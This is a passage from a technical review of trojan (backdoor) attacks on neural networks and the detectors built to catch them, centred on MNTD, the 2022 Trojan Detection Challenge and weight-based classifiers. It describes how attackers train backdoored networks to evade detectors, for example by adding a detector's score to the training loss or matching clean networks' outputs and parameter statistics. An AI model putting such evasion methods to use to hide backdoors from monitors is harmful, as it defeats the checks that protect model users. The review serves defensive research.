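TSA seems to evade detection in large part because it keeps the trojaned network's outputs close to a clean network's, and not only because networks are brittle. An earlier attack called IMC also used adversarial perturbations as triggers, but it preserved only the network's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, MNTD detected IMC with 98.75% accuracy, and SCAn detected it with 91%. IMC and TSA also differ in other ways, such as the shape of the trigger, which may account for some of the gap in detection.

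TSA's triggered images produce low-confidence predictions, so a user could defend against it by discarding all such predictions. Tang and colleagues tried this on a clean MNIST network, treating any prediction with less than 80% confidence as unknown, and accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.61%. They considered this drop too large and expected a larger one on harder tasks. Losing 0.74 percentage points seems acceptable, though, for a user with real reason to fear a trojan.

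### Does a small distance hide the trojan?

Tang and colleagues claim more broadly that backdoor distance indicates how detectable a trojan is in general. To test this, they measured detectability as the best accuracy any of the six detectors achieved on each attack, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. Across the 24 combinations of attack and image dataset, the correlation between detectability and backdoor distance was 0.98.

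The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 24 points form little more than three groups. Sixteen belong to the four attacks with a distance close to 1, and the other eight form two small clusters. A second experiment, in which Tang and colleagues varied the distance of TSA in nine steps on CIFAR-10, is better evidence. Detectability rose with distance.

Detectability here means detection by the best of the detectors they tried. At the smaller distances, it was consistently lower than the backdoor distance, which they took as a sign that better detectors were possible. A new detector could raise TSA's detectability without changing its backdoor distance. The distance also doesn't limit how well such a detector could perform, because the judge in its definition is given one input and one label, while a detector has access to the whole network.

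The gap is widest for weight analysis. Tang and colleagues do have a result about weights. Write $\omega_b$ and $\omega_P$ for the parameters of the trojaned and clean networks, and $\alpha$ for the distance divided by the share of ordinary data on which the trojan works. For the value of $\beta$ that makes the distance smallest, they derive

$$\frac{\kappa\sqrt{mL}}{\lVert\phi(X)\rVert_2}\;\alpha\;\le\;\lVert\omega_b-\omega_P\rVert_2$$

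Here $\kappa$ is how many times rarer triggered images are than their originals in ordinary data, $X$ is a set of $m$ inputs in $L$ classes, and $\phi(X)$ describes how strongly the outputs on those inputs depend on the parameters. The derivation assumes that the outputs change linearly with the parameters, an approximation from the theory of very wide networks.

By the inequality, a trojan with a large distance must change the weights by at least a certain amount, so an attacker who wants a small change needs a small distance. But a small distance doesn't guarantee a small change, because the inequality sets no upper bound on its right-hand side.

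Two networks can carry out the same task with very different weights. Many networks use hidden units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights and bias going into such a unit by ten, and dividing the weights coming out of it by ten, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. The distance between the tasks is then zero, but a weight analysis that records the largest weight in each layer may well detect the difference. An attacker has no reason to rescale weights on purpose, but training on triggered images could have a similar, milder effect on them.

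The size of the change to a network's parameters is a poor guide to how easily the trojan can be detected. Two clean networks that started from different random parameters can be far apart. A linear classifier such as Param can detect trojaned networks by a shift they have in common, even a small one.

The experiments don't address this gap. Tang and colleagues group ABS and TND under "detection on model weights", but ABS stimulates neurons and TND searches for perturbations, so both depend on how the network responds. Neither compares the network's parameter statistics with those of clean networks. The paper's claim that TSA has a theoretical guarantee against unknown detectors is therefore too strong.

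*On the Existence of a Trojaned Twin Model* (Zheng et al., 2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, a clean network has a trojaned counterpart with very similar outputs. This result, too, is only about outputs, not parameters.

Direct evidence shows that a network's parameters can reveal a trojan. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports that its linear classifier works well across many existing collections of trojans. In the Challenge's final round, new detectors perfectly separated another team's evasive trojans from clean networks.

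Starting from a clean network can even help a defender who has a copy of it. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a detector for organisations that repeatedly fine-tune their networks on data they can't fully trust. MIST learns how a network's internal signals change during clean fine-tuning and flags updates that change them differently. A buyer who gets only the finished network has no earlier version to compare it with.

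## Evading a detector that is retrained on the attacker's networks

A defender who has collected some of an attacker's trojaned networks can train a detector on them. This should make the detector hard to evade, because it can learn whatever traces those trojans leave. Most of the evidence on whether attackers can still evade such a detector concerns one meta-classifier, MNTD.

### How MNTD works

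*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, which introduced MNTD, assumes that the defender has clean data amounting to only 2% of the usual training set, or 1,200 digits for MNIST. The defender uses this data to train 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones. Each trojaned network gets its own random trigger, target label and share of poisoned training images, so that the collection covers many kinds of trojan. With so little data the networks are mediocre classifiers, but the defender needs them only as examples of clean and trojaned networks. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones classify only 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the networks that the defender wants to check.

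The defender then needs a short description of each network. MNTD feeds every network the same ten inputs, called queries, and joins the outputs into one list. A digit classifier gives ten probabilities per query, so its description has 100 numbers. A small two-layer neural network turns this list into a score.

The queries start as random noise. Most noise images are useless, because trojaned and clean networks respond to them in much the same way, so MNTD tunes the queries together with the small classifier:

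$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_{10},\;\theta}\;\sum_i L\big(M_\theta(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_{10})),\;b_i\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th example network, $b_i$ is 1 if it is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, $M_\theta$ is the small classifier, and $L$ penalises wrong scores. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust each pixel of each query until the outputs separate trojaned and clean networks as well as possible.

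Preparing all this for MNIST took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and scanning a suspect network then took under three milliseconds. MNTD's average AUROC was above 97% over nine combinations of dataset and trigger type, including images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews. MNTD also detected kinds of trojan that were missing from its training examples. On MNIST, its AUROC was 99.95% against the all-to-all trojan, which has no single target label and makes the network classify each digit as the next one.

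### An attacker who has the detector

MNTD's developers then attacked it themselves. Their attacker knows the tuned queries and the parameters of the small classifier, and adds MNTD's score to the training loss of the trojaned network:

$$L_{\text{train}}+\lambda\,M_\theta(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_{10}))$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ covers both clean and triggered inputs. The attacker can follow the gradient of the score just as the defender did when tuning the queries. With $\lambda=1$ the trojaned networks always evaded MNTD, at a negligible cost in accuracy and attack success rate. (In the poster version of *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, from 2021, the developers put the rate at over 99%.)

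The remedy in the robust version of MNTD is to keep the small classifier's parameters secret. The defender draws them at random, leaves them fixed, and tunes only the queries. The defender can make a new draw for every scan, because the step that takes the most computation, training the 4,096 example networks, needs doing only once. The attacker knows the whole method except the defender's draw, so they make their own draw, tune their own queries, and train a trojaned network that evades the resulting detector.

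These trojans mostly failed to evade the defender's copy. The robust version's AUROC ranged from 75.6% to 97.3% over the nine combinations and averaged 89%, compared with 96% without an attack. The attack lowered its score in all nine cases. MNTD's developers say that detection improved in some cases, and infer that evading the wrong copy can make a trojan easier to find, but those improvements appear only when the robust version under attack is compared with ordinary MNTD not under attack. The attacker also practised on only one copy, and might have done better by practising on many at once.

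In these tests, the defender had example networks containing ordinary trojans it had made itself, but no examples of the evasive trojans. The results therefore apply to the fixed-detector game, with a secret draw added in the robust version. They don't show what happens if the defender can learn from the attacker's networks.

### What "white-box" means in the Challenge

The Evasive Trojans Track of 2022 tested whether trojans could evade a detector trained on the attacker's own networks. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page describes this as a white-box setting, which here means that the detector trains on labelled samples of the trojans it must catch. The term usually refers to access to a network's parameters, and MNTD's developers had used it for an attacker who can see the whole detector. The organisers' server trained MNTD on some of an entrant's trojaned networks, labelled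 as such, and tested it on the rest. MNTD still used only the networks' outputs.

Each submission contained 200 networks with the assigned trojans, and the server applied the 97% limit to their average attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues had trained 600 clean networks for comparison. They gave entrants 200 to imitate, used 200 for practice scores and kept 200 for the final ranking.

A final test therefore involved 400 networks, half of them trojaned. The server used five-fold cross-validation, so it scored each network with a version of MNTD that had not trained on it. It divided the networks into five groups of 80, trained MNTD on four groups, scored the fifth, and repeated this until it had scored every group. It then averaged the five AUROCs.

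The server also ran two fixed detectors, the accuracy check and the random-trigger test for low specificity. A submission's score was the highest AUROC among the three detectors, and the lowest score won. This was meant to stop entrants from winning with trojans that evaded one detector but were easily caught by another.

The submission limits on the Trojan Detection Challenge server hardly restricted practice, because the starter kit contained the evaluation code and teams could retrain MNTD against their own networks on their own machines as often as they liked. One of the organisers, mmazeika (2022), told teams in *Test phase has started* that only the best of their five final attempts would count.

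| Submission | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| Di Tang (first place) | 49.3% |
| NJUST (second place) | 52.6% |
| HRI (third place) | 54.2% |

Di Tang's TSA attack had led the track earlier. By this measure, all three winning teams had reduced every detector's performance to about chance.

### The flaw in the scoring

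But the maximum hides any detector that scores far below 50%, so a score near 50% does not necessarily mean that all three detectors were guessing. The accuracy check, for example, treats inaccurate networks as suspicious. If an entrant's trojaned networks are more accurate than the clean ones, they look less suspicious, and the check's AUROC might fall to 30%. The Challenge's scoring counted this as excellent evasion, but a defender could flip the sign of the detector's score, so that unusually high accuracy is suspicious, and get 70%.

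A sound version of the metric would replace each detector's AUROC $A$ by

$$\max(A,\;1-A)$$

before taking the highest of the three. Suppose a submission gets 30% on the accuracy check, 45% on the specificity test and 50% on MNTD. The Challenge would have given it a score of 50%, and the corrected metric gives it 70%.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their metric rewarded entrants for pushing the two fixed detectors below 50%. They report that, after accounting for this, all the winning submissions still beat the organisers' evasive trojans, and that the winners reduced MNTD's performance to chance. As far as they knew, nobody had completely evaded MNTD under these conditions before.

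They give no corrected scores, so it is unclear how well the flipped fixed detectors would have done against the winners. Their statement implies only that the figure is below 73.9%. A defender might have reached 60% or 70% using only an accuracy check, well above 49.3%.

The result for MNTD is more reliable because MNTD learns from labelled examples which outputs are suspicious. If the trojaned networks in its training groups consistently scored lower than the clean ones, further training would reverse the ranking. An entrant therefore can't exploit MNTD by making trojaned networks consistently score lower than clean ones, so MNTD's chance-level performance probably does mean that it had learned nothing useful.

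### How precise the scores are

Even with a sound metric, 400 networks would be too few to rank the winners. Suppose a detector is useless, so that trojaned and clean networks get scores from the same distribution. With $m$ trojaned and $n$ clean networks, the standard error of its AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}=\sqrt{\frac{401}{480000}}\approx 0.029$$

or about 2.9 percentage points. Useless detectors will therefore score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time, and all three winning scores lie in that range. The gap between first and third place is 4.9 points. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.1 points, so a gap of this size could easily be luck. The gap of 19.7 points between third place and the organisers' evasive trojans could not.

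This calculation treats each score as the AUROC of one detector that ranks all 400 networks. The server instead averaged five AUROCs, each from 40 trojaned and 40 clean networks if the groups were balanced. The formula gives a standard error of 6.5 points for one group and 2.9 for the average of five, the same as before. The figure for the average assumes that the five AUROCs are independent, which isn't quite true because any two of the five versions of MNTD shared most of their training networks.

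The calculation also ignores the maximum. If three independent detectors are all useless, the highest of their AUROCs will be about 52.4% on average. An entrant who pushes the two fixed detectors down to 30% removes them from the contest and brings the expected score back to 50%. So the flaw was worth about 2.4 points, and first and second place were 3.3 points apart. Counting only the best of five attempts lowers the scores again, by up to about 3 points if the attempts are independent. (They probably weren't, as a team's attempts all faced the same clean networks.)

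MNTD's chance-level score therefore means that its true AUROC on the winning trojans was near 50%, perhaps as high as 55%. It was also trained on fewer networks than in its developers' tests, with 320 in each round instead of 4,096. The developers had found that 256 were enough for good results, but they were detecting ordinary trojans. If evasive trojans leave a fainter trace, MNTD might need many more examples to learn it.

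A plausible reason retraining helped so little is that MNTD has only ten queries, too few to cover the different triggers of the 200 networks. The best query for exposing a trojaned network is an image that carries its trigger, and a network with high specificity ignores images that merely resemble it. MNTD must therefore rely on side effects that many of the trojaned networks share, such as slightly odd outputs on noise. An attacker can remove these side effects by keeping the outputs close to those of clean networks.

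### A proof that the attacker wins

Sahabandu and colleagues asked where the contest ends if both sides keep retraining. In their game, a detector $h$ looks at an output $z$ and estimates the probability that it came from a clean network. Let $q_T$ and $q_C$ be the distributions of outputs that trojaned and clean networks give on random inputs. With the task and trojan losses defined as before, the game is

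$$\min_{\theta_T}\max_{\theta_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_T}[\log(1-h(z))]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_C}[\log h(z)]+L_{\text{trojan}}+L_{\text{task}}$$

The defender adjusts the detector's parameters $\theta_D$ to increase the first two terms, which trains the detector to tell the two kinds of output apart. The attacker adjusts the trojaned network's parameters $\theta_T$ to reduce the whole sum. They take turns, each taking a small gradient step. This is the set-up of a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from photographs.

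The proof has two steps. First hold the trojaned network fixed and find the best detector. For each output $z$ it has to maximise $q_T(z)\log(1-h)+q_C(z)\log h$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$h^*(z)=\frac{q_C(z)}{q_T(z)+q_C(z)}$$

If trojaned networks produce some output three times as often as clean networks do, the best estimate of the probability that the output came from a clean network is 1/4.

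Then put $h^*$ back into the game. Apart from a constant, the first two terms become

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q_T\,\Big\|\,\frac{q_T+q_C}{2}\Big)+\mathrm{KL}\Big(q_C\,\Big\|\,\frac{q_T+q_C}{2}\Big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The attacker therefore does best by making $q_T$ equal to $q_C$, and the best detector then outputs 1/2 for every input. In an earlier, 2022 version, Sahabandu and colleagues described this result as the adversary winning "with probability one".

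### What the proof leaves out

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion is narrower than it sounds.

The proof minimises the detection terms separately from the other two losses, on the grounds that the detection terms depend only on random inputs and the other losses only on clean and triggered ones. However, the same parameters produce the network's outputs on all these inputs. If hiding the trojan perfectly makes it work slightly less well, the best compromise is a trojan that is slightly detectable. Sahabandu and colleagues argue that a network has enough parameters to satisfy every goal at once, which is plausible for large networks but is an assumption.

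The proof describes the game's optimum but doesn't show that the players will reach it by alternating gradient steps.

A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. A defender can choose other inputs, as MNTD does when it tunes its queries. A clean network and a trojaned one can behave identically on noise, but the trojan makes them behave differently on an image with the trigger.

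Finally, the detector in the game judges one output at a time, as the 2022 version notes, while MNTD looks at a network's ten outputs together. Looking at outputs together can reveal trojans that single outputs don't. Suppose half of the clean networks answer "3" to both of two queries and half answer "8" to both. Every trojaned network answers "3" to one and "8" to the other, in random order. On each query, half of each group answers "3", so a detector that judges single outputs can only guess, while one that compares a network's two answers is always right.

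### What happened when they played it

On MNIST, the 20 rounds between the attacker and the real MNTD took 67 hours of training. Sahabandu and colleagues also ran the same rounds on two other image datasets and a set of spoken commands. The table shows MNTD's AUROC after the last round.

| Data and trigger | Standard trojan | Attacker moves last | MNTD moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.8% | 0% | 62.3% |
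| MNIST, blended | 100% | 0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.8% | 0% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 96.6% | 0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 98.6% | 0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 93.8% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Speech, patch | 99.4% | 3.6% | 27.7% |
| Speech, blended | 99.9% | 0% | 75.3% |

The last column gives the scores for the retrained detector. Most are between 62% and 88%. They would all be near 50% if the players had reached the theorem's solution and MNTD could do no better than the theorem's detector. Retraining recovered much of what MNTD had lost, especially on CIFAR-10.

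The 27.7% for patch triggers in speech is odd, because a detector properly retrained on the attacker's networks shouldn't rank them backwards. Reversing the ranking would give about 72%. Perhaps MNTD had not finished adapting when the turn ended, in which case the other scores in the column may also be lower than a fully retrained MNTD would have achieved.

The attack also lowered accuracy on clean inputs. On speech, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 74.8% with patch triggers and from 83.1% to 74.1% with blended ones. It fell by 4 to 5 points on CIFAR-100 and by at most 1.2 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might reject the speech or CIFAR-100 networks without running a detector.

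So the Challenge's winners did better against a retrained MNTD than this attack did, although only on MNIST. The theorem's prediction is closer to their result than to the results of the experiments that accompany it. *POSTER* (Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, describes the study as work in progress and its results as preliminary.

### Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR

Sahabandu and colleagues also ran three detectors that don't train on example networks: Neural Cleanse, TABOR and STRIP. TABOR extends Neural Cleanse with rules to reduce false alarms. STRIP mixes an input with other inputs and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same, as it tends to when an image contains a trigger. None of the three was retrained, so these tests belong to the fixed-detector game.

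| Detector | AUROC on standard trojans | AUROC on the evasive trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% to 93% | 50% to 67% |
| STRIP | 64% to 92% | 22% to 59% |
| TABOR | 67% to 91% | 52% to 67% |

The ranges cover the same eight combinations of data and trigger. Sahabandu and colleagues describe the scores on evasive trojans as below or close to 50% in every case, though Neural Cleanse and TABOR scored between 60% and 67% on speech. STRIP's lowest score, 22%, would be 78% if the sign of its output were flipped.

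The game also probably had little to do with these results. To evade the three detectors, the attacker switched to all-to-all trojans, which give Neural Cleanse no single target label to find. MNTD's developers had already shown that this switch is enough by itself. Against all-to-all trojans on MNIST that weren't trained for evasion, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 51% and STRIP 63%. Sahabandu and colleagues compared evasive all-to-all trojans with standard single-target ones, so they can't separate the effect of switching trojan types from that of the evasive training. Their experiment therefore doesn't support their suggestion that the attack works largely regardless of the detection method.

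### Detectors that read weights

The game does not cover weight analysis, because Sahabandu and colleagues study only detectors that use outputs, and both $q_T$ and $q_C$ are output distributions. They argue that a network has parameters to spare, but this may even help a defender who inspects those parameters, since an attacker who changes more of them to meet an additional goal has more changes to hide.

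The theorem also cannot be extended from outputs to parameters. A network's parameters determine its response to every possible image, including images with the trigger. If trojaned and clean networks had identically distributed parameters, clean networks would respond to triggers as the attacker intends just as often as trojaned ones do. Unless that happens, some function of the parameters must separate the two groups, at least partly, though finding or computing it may take far too long. Outputs would also separate the groups, at least partly, if the detector could try every input. The theorem allows a perfect disguise only because it limits the inputs to noise.

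The Evasive Trojans Track also left out weight analysis. All three of its detectors worked from outputs, although the organisers' companion paper included a weight-based detector, Param. The Trojan Detection Challenge's rules for the detection track, by contrast, expressly accepted any feature derived from a network's trained parameters. In the evasive track, the entrants who reduced MNTD to chance would have earned no reward for hiding anything in the weights.

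## New detectors against the same evasive trojans

The NJUST team came second in the Evasive Trojans Track with trojans that a retrained MNTD could not distinguish from clean networks. In November 2022, the Challenge's organisers trained new networks with NJUST's method and asked teams to find the trojans, and two teams found all of them.

### The Final Round and the Detection Track

This Final Round used 1,000 MNIST networks, half of them trojaned, with equal numbers of patch and blended triggers. The earlier Detection Track used the organisers' own evasive trojans on four image datasets. Mazeika and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS on the Final Round networks, and all three did worse than on the organisers' trojans. The table gives the AUROCs of these baselines and of the top three teams in each round.

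| Detector or team | Detection Track | Final Round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Exness | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| QCRI | 99.96% | not in top three |
| HRI | 99.5% | not in top three |
| Di Tang | not in top three | 100.00% |
| IUB | not in top three | 100.00% |

With 500 clean and 500 trojaned networks, there are 250,000 pairs to rank, so a score that rounds to 100.00% allows at most 12 mistakes. The standard error for a useless detector is about 1.8 points, which makes the MNTD and ABS scores indistinguishable from guessing. Neural Cleanse detected some sign of the trojans, but it was too weak to be useful.

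Some of the gap between the baselines and the teams may come from how the organisers implemented the baselines. In *Primary Round Concluded*, mmazeika (2022) told teams that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse for different software and adapted ABS to the competition's networks, and had not yet asked the original authors to check either version. But a flawed implementation is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points in one round and 40 in the other.

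Under the original rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers were to use the method of the evasive track's winner, which was Di Tang. They used NJUST's instead and gave no reason. The two teams' scores in the evasive track were close enough for the difference to be luck, so NJUST's trojans may have been just as evasive. Still, the Final Round says nothing directly about how well Di Tang's trojans would have survived. (Di Tang ended up sharing first place for detecting the runner-up's trojans.)

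### What the defenders had to work with

The teams had no labelled examples of NJUST's trojans. mmazeika (2022), in *Final Round Dataset*, explained that the organisers left out a training set because they wanted to see how a change of attack affected existing detectors. The Trojan Detection Challenge had told teams to run their earlier methods "without modification". These conditions were harder for the defenders than those of the new-detector game, in which they can study labelled examples before they choose a design. MNTD had presumably learned only from the organisers' trojans, so its 49.8% is probably not a second failure of retraining.

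The defenders did have several advantages. The Detection Track's training set gave them about 250 labelled MNIST networks, half of them trojaned. The trojans in the Final Round had the same distribution of triggers and target labels and differed mainly in how they were planted.

Teams could also analyse the 1,000 unlabelled networks together. The rules allowed clustering, which sorts networks into groups without labels, and pseudo-labelling, which uses a detector's own predictions as labels for further training. Suppose an old detector gets only 75% on the new trojans but is right about nearly all of the 100 networks it scores highest and the 100 it scores lowest. A team can retrain the detector on those 200 networks to adapt it to the new trojans. A buyer with a single downloaded network couldn't use these methods, and Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether the winners used anything like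 them.

NJUST had no chance to respond, because the evasive track had ended by the time the Final Round opened on 2 November. The Trojan Detection Challenge closed three days later.

### Statistics and sequences

The detectors from Exness and IUB were meta-classifiers that worked directly on a network's parameters, whereas MNTD works on the network's outputs. The main obstacle to using parameters is that a network has far more of them than an image has pixels. The teams had only a few hundred labelled networks to train on, and a flexible classifier with so many inputs and so few examples can easily overfit.

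The Exness team got around this by reducing each layer's parameters to simple summary statistics, joining the statistics from all the layers into one list, and training simple regressors on it. Mazeika and colleagues don't list the statistics, but suppose there were six, such as the minimum, maximum and mean, for each of ten sets of parameters. Each network would then become a list of 60 numbers, and a few hundred examples are enough to fit a simple regressor to that many inputs.

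An experiment in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, by Huster, Lin and colleagues, suggests why it helps to keep the layers separate. On a set of image classifiers from TrojAI, the average size of the weights was useless for detecting trojans, with an accuracy of 50%, even though one might expect a trojaned network to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately reached 64%. Huster and colleagues admitted that they had no strong explanation for why the per-layer sizes worked at all.

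Summary statistics did well on three of the four image collections but not on the traffic signs, where the networks had a different architecture, the vision transformer. Exness also used trigger inversion, and most winning teams switched methods between collections, so the 99.98% comes from a mixture of detectors. According to Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), its three-person team tried three approaches in four months.

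The IUB team treated each network's raw parameters as a sequence and applied a deep time-series classifier to it. Such classifiers are made for long sequences of measurements, such as a heart trace, and can learn patterns that span neighbouring values. Using the raw sequence keeps information that summary statistics lose, such as which values are next to each other. Mazeika and colleagues give no further details, so it isn't clear what pattern the classifier found.

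### A linear classifier and the order of the weights

Huster and colleagues later applied their linear classifier to the 2022 networks. With a network's parameters in a list $t$, the classifier's score is

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot t+b)}}$$

where training on labelled networks sets the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$. A positive coefficient means that a larger value of that parameter makes a trojan more likely.

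Most parameters are no help, so the method first discards them. It picks the 25 layers' worth of parameters that best separate the training networks, then tests each remaining parameter as a detector by itself and keeps the 1,000 with the largest

$$\sigma_k=\left|\mathrm{AUROC}_k-0.5\right|$$

A parameter with an AUROC of 20% is as useful as one with 80%, because a negative coefficient reverses its ranking. The method also divides each set of parameters by its standard deviation so that differences in overall scale don't dominate.

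This assumes that the same position in the list means the same thing in every network. That is roughly true if all the networks began as copies of one pretrained network, as in most TrojAI rounds. In 2022, each trojaned network began as a copy of a clean one, but the clean networks had started from different random parameters, so a hidden unit that detects loops might be the third unit in one network and the fortieth in another.

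An invented example shows how random ordering can hide a difference between clean and trojaned networks. Suppose a layer has three weights, which are 1, 2 and 3 in clean networks and 0, 2 and 4 in trojaned ones, in random order in both. Any single position is equally likely to be larger in either kind of network, the weights sum to 6 in both, and no weighted sum of the three positions does better than guessing. After sorting, the weights are always 1, 2, 3 in clean networks and 0, 2, 4 in trojaned ones, so the last position alone separates them perfectly.

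Huster and colleagues sort each set of parameters in a network. The sorted list is in effect a very detailed set of summary statistics, because its first entry is the minimum, its middle entry is the median and its last is the maximum. The method is therefore closely related to Exness's.

They tested it on the Detection Track's labelled training networks, 250 for each image collection, by repeatedly holding out a tenth of them. These were the AUROCs:

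| Image collection | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Without sorting, the method did about as well as guessing on MNIST and GTSRB. With sorting, it generally needed about 50 labelled networks to work well. It did worst on MNIST, the only collection in the Final Round, and Huster and colleagues didn't test it on NJUST's trojans.

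Sorting has a price, since it discards the information about which weight belongs to which unit. On TrojAI image classifiers fine-tuned from a common ancestor, it lowered the AUROC for all three architectures, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80. (On the public leaderboard for the same round, though, the versions with and without sorting both scored 0.99.)

The perfect score on CIFAR-100 without sorting is puzzling. It may have arisen because the trojaned networks differed from the clean ones in many weights at once. If all the weights in a layer shift slightly upwards, their sum rises whatever their order, and an unsorted linear classifier can detect the increase. A trojan might cause such a shift, but so might longer training.

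### Detecting the trojan or detecting the training

The organisers made each trojaned network in the Detection Track by further training a finished clean network. They don't report giving the clean networks in the dataset any further training. *论文阅读笔记* describes the same procedure for the companion paper, with a separate batch of clean networks as starting points. So it seems that only the trojaned networks had a second stage of training. If so, a classifier that learned to recognise this stage would have scored very well without detecting trojans as such. The ban on loopholes, which mmazeika announced in *Addition to the competition rules* (2022) after a participant found one, didn't rule this out, because it allowed detectors to use any feature of the trained parameters.

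The companion paper had already found one trace of the second stage, a shared drift in parameters, and added the randomisation loss because of it. But the organisers' description of the Detection Track's networks mentions only the matching and specificity losses. If the organisers left randomisation out of those networks, Exness's statistics may have found a weakness they knew about.

A third group of networks would show whether a detector mostly recognises trojans or further training. The organisers could have made this group by training clean networks further for just as long, with the same matching loss but no trojan. Suppose a detector gives clean networks an average score of 0.1 and trojaned ones 0.9. If the third group averages 0.8, the detector has mostly learned to recognise further training, and if it averages 0.15, it has mostly learned to recognise trojans. MIST, the detector of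 Pasini and colleagues, relies on this kind of comparison. The difference matters to a buyer because people often fine-tune clean networks, and a detector of further training would flag many of them.

Other results suggest that differences in training history don't fully explain the linear classifier's success. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks, some clean and some trojaned, from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Neither group had a second stage of training, yet with sorting and only 20 labelled examples, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.95. In most TrojAI rounds, clean and trojaned networks alike were fine-tuned versions of a common ancestor, and the method scored at least 0.89 in five of six rounds. It failed in the round where the test trojans differed from the training ones. So ordinary trojans do leave a trace in the weights, but none of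 these trojans came from the evasive training used in 2022.

The best evidence on the evasive trojans comes from another part of the Challenge, the Target Label Prediction Track, where every network was trojaned and teams had to name the label that the trojan produced. Recognising the second stage of training could not help, because all the networks had been through it. The winning team, HRI, was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse and 28.6% for MNTD. PurdueRutgers reached 96.2% with two newer forms of trigger inversion.

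Teams were much less successful at locating the trigger. The standard measure divides the area where the guessed and true patches overlap by the total area they cover. HRI won with 28.4%, the score two patches of equal size would get if 44% of each overlapped. Neural Cleanse scored 6.6%. The organisers' trojans therefore hid the trigger's exact shape fairly well, but not the label it produced.

There was no such track for NJUST's trojans, and Mazeika and colleagues don't describe how NJUST trained them. The perfect scores fit two explanations. NJUST may also have started from finished clean networks, in which case a detector of further training would have carried over to the Final Round without any new examples. Or trojans with similar triggers may leave similar traces however the attacker plants them, which would also have let detectors carry over.

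### What the reversal means for an attacker

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that evading existing detectors is no strong assurance that a trojan will evade new ones. One counterexample is enough to support this, and the Final Round provides a clear one. The winners caught NJUST's networks, though they may have detected the training rather than the trojan. The target-label results support the same conclusion without that uncertainty, because better trigger inversion succeeded where Neural Cleanse had done badly.

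The new detectors were less surprising than this suggests, though. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) had already presented a detector that needs no inputs. It applies a standard outlier test to the final layer's weights to find a class whose weights differ from the rest, and it detected every trojan on the usual research datasets. The Challenge's evasive track had no detector of this type. The Final Round shows that the track's narrow test was worth little, but it is weaker evidence that defenders can keep inventing new methods when they need them.

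Mazeika and colleagues also suggested that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, and called this good news for defenders. The Challenge gives this only modest support, because the evasive track did not reward attackers for hiding that mark. No attacker in the Challenge had the chance to train against Exness's detector. One who knew about it could compute the same statistics during training and penalise any difference from clean networks, much as MNTD's developers did when they attacked their own detector.

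In the notation of the three games, the Final Round measured the best score that defenders achieved against one attack, $a_{\text{NJUST}}$. The value of the new-detector game is the score against the best attack available, so all that follows is

$$V_{\text{new}}=\min_{a\in A}\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}} s(D,a)\;\le\;\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}} s(D,a_{\text{NJUST}})=100\%$$

This upper limit holds by definition, since AUROC cannot exceed 100%. Showing that defenders have the advantage would require a lower limit that holds for every attack, and defeating any number of individual attacks would not prove such a limit.

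The networks were also tiny. The MNIST classifiers had five layers, and a trojan may be easier to hide in a network with spare capacity. Huster and colleagues found some support for this in a TrojAI round with language models. On question answering, the hardest task, their detector did better on the two simpler models than on RoBERTa, the most complex. But spare capacity also depends on the task. Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that even a small network may have plenty, which might be why the linear classifier did worse on MNIST than on the harder image collections. Huster and colleagues suggest, but had not tried, training networks no larger than their task requires as a defence, so that a trojan has to disturb weights that are already in use.

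## Whether detectors carry over to attacks the organisers did not sample

NJUST built the trojans in the Challenge's Final Round to evade detection. A detector can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it, because the trojan is of a kind that the detector's builders never saw. TrojAI provides the most evidence on this because it ran more than twenty rounds and its test team could rerun old detectors on other networks.

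### Over-fitting and over-specialisation

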